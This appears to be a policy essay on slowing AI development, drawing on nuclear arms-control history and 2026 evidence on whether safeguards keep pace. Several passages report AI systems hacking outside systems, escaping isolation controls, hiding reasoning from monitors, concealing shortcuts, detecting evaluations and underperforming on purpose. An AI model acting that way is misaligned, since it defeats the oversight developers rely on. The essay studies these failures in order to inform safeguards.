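If America had a six-month lead, it could stop completely for six months before China caught up. It could work at half speed for twelve months, or at 90 percent of full speed for five years. The argument that China would catch up is therefore very strong against an indefinite American halt and much weaker against a modest slowdown. It hardly applies to a limit that China also keeps, though the two countries might not be able to agree on one or verify it.

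Supporters of pressing on could reply that even a small loss of speed matters if recursive self-improvement turns a narrow lead into a wide one. This could happen, but faster self-improvement would also leave the leading country less time to find out whether its systems were safe, so it would increase the danger as well as the value of the lead.

### Leaving safety to the companies

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, opposes a coordinated slowdown. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports his view that each developer has both a duty and a reason to go no faster than it safely can. He argues that companies can already slow down on their own and that they face "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia says each company should take its time until it is confident that the market would appreciate its product. "We don't need any new laws, we don't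 need new regulations," he said. Developers would probably buy Nvidia's chips more slowly if they paced their work, so Huang has a financial interest in the question, but that does not make his argument wrong.

Developers know more about their models than regulators do, and they can change a safeguard in a day, while changing a law may take years. Elon Musk supports a slowdown but doubts that officials without deep technical knowledge can tell whether a model is ready for release. He would give competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they have the skill to find its faults and a reason to report them. But competitors would also have a reason to exaggerate the faults, so someone would still have to settle disputes.

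David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a faulty product can sue its maker. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, contrasts this with a system in which the government approves models in advance. Liability has an advantage over market pressure alone because it can protect people who are not customers. It also gives companies a reason to be careful without letting the largest ones help write rules that keep out smaller rivals. The European Union's strict product liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026.

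But a company held liable for damage cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company's owners can lose only $2 trillion, so their expected loss is $20 billion and they would have a reason to count only a tenth of the harm. Liability therefore works best for damage that a company could pay for and a court could trace, and does very little about a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to sue.

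*Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) notes that the White House science adviser told developers they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. Häggström would go further and say that they must stop. The advice assumes that a company would reduce the danger by stopping, but a less careful rival might take its place.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

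The administration wrote its preference for self-policing into the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", an accord that Trump and six technology leaders signed on September 29, 2026. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI in general.

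According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is responsible under the accord for the safety of its own technology and should earn the trust of customers and the public. Companies should also set up four layers of controls and audits.

The first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in deployment. These controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways. The second layer is an internal team that checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems. The third is an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors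 receives reports from all these groups and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and the companies committed to the steps whether or not that happens. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

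Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "a form of protection". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also said he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, but did not suggest any members. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", whereas Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", Basu reports. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

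The layers could help. If three independent checks each missed one serious fault in five, together they would miss only one in 125. But the outside auditor and the board may rely on the same tests and records as the company's own staff. If a model hid its reasoning from the company's monitors, as Mills's sources describe, the other layers might miss the problem too.

A company could also ignore the faults its auditor finds. That would break its commitment, but it wouldn't violate any new rule. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that money will drive companies' decisions unless regulation changes what is profitable, and calls an unrestrained race for market share and investment "a recipe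 for the worst possible outcomes". Signatories also have influence over the government that might regulate them. Brockman and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump.

The accord is meant to build public trust, which was low before the signing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. Trust may recover if products work well and incidents become rarer, but everyday reliability is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

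The case for pressing on depends mainly on whether developers can keep control of the models they are racing to build. If they can, an American lead is valuable, and the accord's layers give companies a reasonable way to catch ordinary mistakes. If the more pessimistic employees at Anthropic and OpenAI are right and developers lose control, reaching the next model before China would expose Americans to the danger sooner.

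## What nuclear history is used to argue

People appeal to the history of nuclear weapons to argue for stopping the AI race, slowing it down or winning it. People on all three sides can find support in that history because it includes a failed plan for international ownership, a treaty that slowed the spread of the bomb, caps on missiles and a long stand-off between enemies who could destroy each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. A lesson from nuclear history applies to AI only if AI shares the features that made the original arrangement succeed or fail.

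### International ownership

In June 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented it on a new United Nations commission, offered to give them up once a system of international control was working. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry in every country, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Any country that broke the rules would be punished, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment.

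Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

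Each side had good reason to object to the order of steps the other proposed. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while America still had the only bombs, and Gromyko's plan would have disarmed America before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Stalin, whose bomb programme was already under way, might not have accepted any terms.

The closest AI proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that many countries run together. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare it to the Baruch Plan and say it has attracted less interest from policymakers than a national project would. An international AI authority would also face a new obstacle, because it would have to take over private companies such as OpenAI, whereas governments owned the atomic plants in 1946.

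The dispute over which side must act first would also return. Either China would have to admit inspectors before America gave up its lead, or America would have to slow down before it could check on China. Under Lifland's plan, America goes first by pausing. Plan S, the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, gives both countries the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. This makes the treaty easier to sign but harder to enforce.

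Taking small steps would reduce the risk to whichever side goes first. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, revives a Cold War method called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction, in which one power makes a modest voluntary concession and keeps pressing the others to match it. McNamara thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first, because it cares less about military advantage and would gain from a slower race, since it is behind. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research is a similar step in the race between companies.

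### Inspection in exchange for benefits

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for more modest controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they would get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to work towards disarmament.

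McNamara credits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the stigma of breaking it, with helping to prevent a rapid spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Inspection works partly because a bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and designs its checks to detect the loss of that much. Inspectors can also infer something about uranium's purpose from its enrichment, because fuel for an ordinary power station contains about 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons material about 90 percent. Even so, Iraq ran a secret programme alongside the sites it had declared, and the agency learned its full extent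 only after the 1991 Gulf War.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman suggested an equivalent of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Demis Hassabis has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide. The US commission can refuse to license a power station, but the IAEA cannot shut anything down. It reports violations to the Security Council, where permanent members still have the veto that Baruch objected to. An "IAEA for AI" might therefore discover a dangerous training run and be unable to stop it.

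Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips in data centres, and inspectors would confirm that old chips are destroyed. This looks feasible, since few companies can make the chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But a chip has no equivalent of an enrichment level, because the same chip can both train a dangerous model and answer customers' questions. And anyone who steals a trained model gets its capabilities without needing the chips that trained it.

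The nuclear bargain might be easier to copy than the inspections. The leading AI countries could offer other countries chips or strong models if they accepted safeguards. But the offer would be worth little to a country that could download a nearly equal model for free.

The treaty also did very little about the race between the leading nuclear powers. The world's nuclear arsenal continued to grow until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. The NPT is therefore a poor model for slowing down OpenAI or China, though it is a reasonable one for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small states, which is how Hendrycks and his co-authors use it. Even its members now struggle to agree on it, and their 2026 review conference ended without a consensus document (Perry World House, 2026).

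### Caps on missiles

Limits on the leading nuclear powers came later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how America had lost most of its large nuclear lead over the Soviet Union by the early 1960s. Both countries still looked for an advantage by putting more warheads on each missile and building better defences, and the resulting instability led them to arms control.

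On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. The first, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. On land, the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later reduced to one. American officials justified both agreements as "stabilizing", according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

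A cap on missiles was much safer when defences were capped too, because defences can make it worthwhile to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, that 300 would survive a surprise attack, and that 100 are enough to devastate the attacker. Neither side then gains by striking first, and neither needs more missiles. Now suppose one side builds 250 interceptors that each stop one missile. They would be nearly useless against all 1,000 missiles, but if their owner struck first, they could cut the retaliation from 300 missiles to 50, too few to devastate it. The other side would have to fear a first strike and would probably build more missiles.

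Amodei cites nuclear arms control agreements, which left each side its deterrent, when he argues for coordination with authoritarian governments. A country with 1,000 missiles, for example, can deter a rival whether the rival has 1,000 or 1,500. The comparison holds if a country can likewise have enough AI to be secure even when its rival has more. A country that is behind in AI also still has its nuclear weapons, so it can accept second place without being defenseless.

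Hendrycks and colleagues list ways in which very advanced AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, such as finding submarines hidden in the ocean, locating mobile missile launchers or making missile defence work. If leaders came to expect this, they would need AI that matched their rival's to feel secure. A speed limit would not solve the problem, because it slows both countries but still lets the one that is ahead gain these capabilities first. Amodei's comparison is therefore most convincing for limits that take effect before AI can threaten a nuclear arsenal.

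The 1972 agreement also shows how rivals work around a cap. It limited launchers but not warheads, so when the United States put three warheads on each of its 550 Minuteman III missiles, the 1,650 warheads counted as 550 launchers. A limit on the computation used to train a model would have a similar gap, because it would not cover improvements in training methods. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate mentioned earlier, then after five years, the length of the SALT I freeze, a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start.

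Another difficulty is time. The first cap on nuclear missiles came 27 years after the first bomb. In a passage that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that the system for checking a later missile treaty took decades to build and that "We don't have that long". The negotiations for the first cap took only about two and a half years, because both governments already wanted a deal and had satellites that could count silos. Even that is a long time if AI progress is speeding up.

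New START, the last remaining cap on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. President Putin had offered to keep the treaty's limits for another year, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated it for the United States, told senators she supported this. The Quincy Institute had suggested an informal deal between Putin and Trump as a stopgap. Perry World House blames the failure to preserve the limits mainly on the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal. Kroenig and Marine (2026) point out in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that no enforceable limits apply to nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s.

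They expect China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and think treaties between two countries are no longer adequate. Three powers are much harder to satisfy than two. If America wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants as many as America and China combined, no numbers will satisfy both unless China has none. An AI agreement might avoid this problem for a while, since only two countries are near the front of the race. But it would have the same weakness as New START, because a third country's progress or a war unrelated to AI could end it.

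### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that countries would keep a promise to stop, and expect fear to restrain them instead. A country that races to build superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of it, and may be able to dominate them if it keeps control, so its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project either way. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which any attack would bring a devastating reply.

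The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first break into developers' phones and messages. Hackers or insiders might then secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, a government could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then attack with missiles. Burying data centres would offer some protection, but they would take three to five times as long to build and cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still sabotage them.

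Hendrycks and his co-authors think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already exists and mainly needs maintenance. They argue that governments should make the steps of escalation known to everyone, build large data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. The threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections, so that rivals could leave ordinary data centres alone. The stand-off is meant to be temporary and to allow time for better verification.

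This differs from nuclear deterrence in an important way. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see. Under MAIM, a government has to act before a project succeeds, on the evidence of its spies. Let *q* be the probability that the project would end in disaster or domination, *H* the harm this would do, *p* the probability that sabotage would prevent it and *C* the expected cost of the conflict that might follow. Sabotage is worthwhile if

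*pqH* > *C*.

If *H* is 100, *C* is 10 and *p* is one half, a government should act when *q* is above 20 percent. But *q* is very hard to estimate. Chinese leaders might estimate it at 30 percent for an American project whose managers estimate it at 5 percent. The Americans would then see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack. Inspections could bring the two estimates closer together.

Secret sabotage also fails to deter. Hendrycks and colleagues like methods that resemble ordinary bad luck in training, because they cause less diplomatic trouble. But a developer that blames bad luck simply tries again. Visible sabotage could deter developers, but it is more likely to start a war.

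The historical record gives the proposal limited support. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Countries have mostly attacked the nuclear programmes of weaker states. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment for enriching uranium. The Syrian reactor never operated, but American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to negotiate away its programme have not yet succeeded, according to Perry World House. Unlike China and the United States today, none of these targets had nuclear weapons.

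An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the logic of deterrence fails if the first country to build artificial general intelligence gains an overwhelming advantage. Each government would then launch an unfinished, unsafe system to prevent the other from launching first. The article disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mostly about whether sabotage would come in time. Rivals can probably interrupt a project that takes years and depends on a few enormous sites. But if the last few generations of models take weeks each, as they might with recursive self-improvement, rivals may not find out until it is too late. That risk would give them a reason to attack much earlier, on weaker evidence.

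### Where the comparison breaks down

Some critics think nuclear history is entirely the wrong model for AI policy. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that AI is a general-purpose technology and differs too fundamentally from nuclear technology for the comparison to guide policy. He prefers practical rules for each sector. McNamara argues that because AI affects nearly everything, while nuclear weapons belong to military security, governments would find it hard even to agree on which dangers to put first.

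Sector-specific rules make sense for an AI system that reads X-rays or approves loans, because a regulator already knows the work. They would not easily cover a model that a company uses internally to help build its successor, because no sector has used that model yet. The nuclear comparison is more useful for this narrower problem.

Another difference is that governments built nuclear weapons and have tightly controlled them, as McNamara notes, while private companies are building frontier AI to sell it. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whose argument Fujimoto and Benz summarise, add that AI is digital and advances too quickly for slow negotiations. Perry World House thinks people often overstate these obstacles to agreements on military AI. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, and commercial testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to write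 into an agreement than secret government ones. Slow adoption helps answer the concern about speed for armed forces, but a developer can use a new model in its own research almost at once.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the head of an AI company, who can release a model that might eventually contribute to harming millions of people, though only if other people misused it. She also quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on a problem with the comparison, which argues that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a powerful and widely usable technology.

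Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch. Amodei's proposal to let the government block a model's training or release would similarly keep AI companies from making those decisions alone.

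Once an AI model is released, others can copy it. McNamara points out that many AI technologies are easy to reproduce after someone has done the difficult work, which would put a treaty based on stigma under serious pressure. A country that learned the design of a bomb would still need plutonium, whereas someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than are needed to train it.

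Gibbons also objects to describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. A US congressional commission recommended such a programme for AI in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The original project should make people cautious about racing because of a guess about an enemy's progress. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By late 1944, the Allies had strong evidence that Germany was not close to having one, but the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. *Superintelligence Strategy* adds a practical objection for AI, which is that rivals could see a huge desert data centre by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed before responding.

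The Manhattan Project also had to consider a danger from the technology itself, because some of its physicists feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Physicists could calculate that risk because they understood the reactions involved. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that a new AI model will escape its developer's control, and some of the people building such models estimate the danger from AI at far above three in a million.

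After the test, nuclear danger came mostly from people and accidents. Warheads do not act on their own, whereas in July OpenAI's agents got past the controls meant to isolate them. A treaty that made every government behave sensibly would remove most of the danger from nuclear weapons, but AI developers would still face the technical problem of building a system that does what they want.

CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. Loss of control could be sudden, but many other harms from AI would build up gradually, and a long series of ordinary fixes may be the right response to them.

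### Safety devices added after bombs were in service

Nuclear history includes a case of precautions being added in stages to a dangerous technology already in use. The United States made its nuclear weapons much safer after it had deployed thousands of them.

Crews carrying early nuclear bombs kept the nuclear core separate and inserted it during the flight. If the aircraft crashed on take-off, the conventional explosives might go off, but there could be no nuclear explosion. In the later 1950s, the military began to adopt sealed weapons with the core permanently inside. These were quicker to use in a war, but their safety depended entirely on internal devices.

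On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One of them went through most of the steps toward detonation as it fell. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs also crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Conventional explosives in some of their bombs went off and scattered plutonium.

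| What prompted the change | What the United States did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress found weak American control over bombs at NATO bases in 1960 | Ordered coded locks for weapons in Europe | 1962 |
| The crashes near Palomares and Thule | Stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons aboard | 1968 |
| Several accidents, including Goldsboro | Introduced an electrical system designed to stay safe in a crash or fire | From 1977 |
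| Explosives going off in crashes | Introduced an explosive that is much harder to set off by accident | From the late 1970s |

The electrical system shows how careful the engineering became. A barrier isolates the parts that can set off the bomb. Switches called strong links let power through only when they receive a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Other parts, called weak links, fail early in a fire, so the bomb stops working before the heat can damage the strong links.

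But the precautions came slowly. The American arsenal peaked at more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, ten years before any warhead had this system. In 1990, an expert panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell found that only about half the arsenal had it and about a quarter had the safer explosive. Part of the reason was that making weapons safer could make them perform worse. Officers worried that a coded lock might stop a weapon from working in a war. The warheads on American submarine missiles still use the older explosive, which is more powerful for its weight.

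No accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, but this is rather weak evidence that adding safeguards along the way was good enough. The US Defense Department has listed 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If each had carried a 9 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of getting through all 32 without one. The record is even less reassuring because some of those weapons had no core inside and so could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

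In 1968, the Pentagon set a standard of no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion in any accident. Showing with 95 percent confidence, from experience alone, that its weapons met this standard would have required about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion, so engineers had to rely on their understanding of how the parts would behave in a fire or a crash. AI developers cannot rely nearly as much on their understanding of a model, so their case for safety has to depend more on the experience they gain from releasing models.

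The case also differs from an if-then commitment. The military did not wait for each safeguard before deploying the next weapon, and it learned mostly from crashes which safeguards were missing. It could then take bombers off patrol or bring weapons in for repair, but a developer cannot recall model weights once they are published. A model may also become better at evading its safeguards as it becomes more capable, a problem that nuclear weapons did not pose.

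The case for sharing safety methods with rivals transfers more easily from nuclear weapons to AI. The United States had good reason to want locks on Soviet weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch could have started a war. In 1962, American officials talked publicly about the locks on their own weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would consider adopting similar ones. A frontier AI developer has the same kind of reason to tell its rivals how it contains its agents, because it could be harmed if their agents escape.

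## Whether safeguards have kept up so far

AI developers who add safeguards in stages do not have the decades that nuclear engineers had. Anthropic took about seven months to deploy its ASL-3 protections after describing them. Safeguards that take this long can keep up only if models develop dangerous new capabilities slowly enough. The speed of improvement is hard to measure, partly because the newest models pass nearly everything in the older tests. In November 2026, OpenAI published its record on pretraining loss, a measure that remains useful as models improve.

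### What OpenAI's loss figures measure

A language model starts out as a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct next piece probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as *p* gets smaller. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict well, and that other training methods mainly put it to use.

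The figures cover 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability that models assigned to the correct next piece of code rose by about 2 percent a year before the break and 17 percent a year after it. On the fitted lines, loss fell more in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

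The reason for the break is less clear. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems and then worked through a backlog of improvements. The steep line may therefore soon flatten, which is a good reason not to extend it into 2027. This explanation would have been little help to anyone building safeguards in 2026, because the stronger models arrived just as quickly whatever the cause.

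Loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss. They scored 127 and 149 for capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that OpenAI's loss had broken its trend while two general measures of capability, ECI and MCI, had not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. The sevenfold figure therefore does not mean that models are gaining dangerous abilities seven times as fast.

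This matters for staged safeguards because Pachocki wants to use loss to set the stages. Each developer would adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Two of them, in Lorica's summary, are that a company held at the limit would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems, and that it could use the wait to find better ways to train. A common limit would also require companies to measure loss on the same test text. Each company now uses its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the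 shapes of the two curves but not their heights, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

### How much of the speed comes from AI

If models are improving faster because AI now does much of the research, each generation could leave less time to build safeguards than the last. The speed-up may happen only once if a new training method caused it. Amodei believes AI's help with research is the main cause.

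In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the speed-up in Anthropic's models. On ECI, which combines many tests into one score, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough, so Anthropic's may have come from adopting the same training method later.

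METR had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied the question, but it acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible readings. The commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, also fitted the data quite well. Google's experience may be different. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it.

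A more direct approach is to test how well models do research. Chips for experiments are scarce, so a researcher who chooses experiments well makes faster progress with the same equipment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems, including how to select training data and how to make a model resist harmful prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model read the results and designed the next one. It could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked with the same coding agent and limits. The best human attempt on each problem was the standard for judging the models.

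Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation the model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert used 40 hours of computation and the model used 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone barely changed the result. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

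Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every fourteen months before. But their final scores, regardless of how much computation they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reach a good result much sooner, but their final results are not much better. Over the seven months that Anthropic needed for its ASL-3 protections, the efficiency trend implies a fivefold gain and the final-score trend a gain of about 40 percent. Efficiency is probably more important for recursive self-improvement while chips are scarce, although a lasting loop would also need better research results.

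Unlike in most research, the models in TasteVal did not have to choose which problems were worth solving, and each problem came with a quick and reliable way to score an answer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The best experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

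The study classified 540 submissions from models and found no truly new idea in any of them. The experts' submissions, which mostly combined known methods, contained none either, so the result does not show that people still have an advantage in originality. Forty hours on one chip is a poor setting in which to test for one. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their efficiency trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which moved its median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at small, tidy problems grows at the same rate as skill at frontier research.

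### Whether tests reveal danger in time

Staged safeguards also depend on noticing when a model needs them. One source of evidence is a model's written reasoning, which may reveal a plan to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) described how Google accidentally spoiled this evidence in one training run. Google meant to penalize the model for taking shortcuts, but it also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

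A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and the second may be easier to learn. A developer who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to would have thought the penalty was a great success. Google had another way of finding shortcuts, so it could see that it was not, and it cites the accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

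Developers can avoid repeating this careless mistake, but the effect remains a concern because they may create the same pressure without applying any penalty. If a company trains several versions of a model and keeps the one whose reasoning looks cleanest, it may be choosing the version that writes down the least of its reasoning.

OpenAI found a related problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. According to the model's system card (the safety document published with it), quoted by Mowshowitz, the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Such a model might behave better when it detects a test than it would otherwise.

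A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some thresholds more than others, depending on what they measure. OpenAI's Critical rating for cybersecurity measures what a model can do, and a model could hide an ability only by performing badly on purpose. Such tests can still produce alarming results, as when OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical. Google's report on Argon considers deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's new reviews before staff use a model also assess what the model will try to do and whether monitors would notice. A model that recognises tests weakens that evidence even without hiding any ability.

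A missed warning makes a safeguard late even if engineers could have built it on time. Suppose a developer tests a new model every *k* months, and each test misses a dangerous ability with probability *m*. The developer will then find the ability, on average,

*km*/(1 − *m*) months

after the first model that has it. With a new model every two months, a test that misses the ability half the time gives an average delay of two months. One that misses it 80 percent of the time gives a delay of eight, which comes on top of the time needed to build the safeguard. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats each test as a fresh chance. If models have learned to recognise a particular test, it may fail on every new one.

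Test awareness is therefore a problem for staging even when developers are careful, because a company could carry out every test in its plan honestly and still put a model in the wrong stage. The company could add the safeguard without waiting for proof that the model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic has done in doubtful cases, but then the threshold plays little part in the decision.

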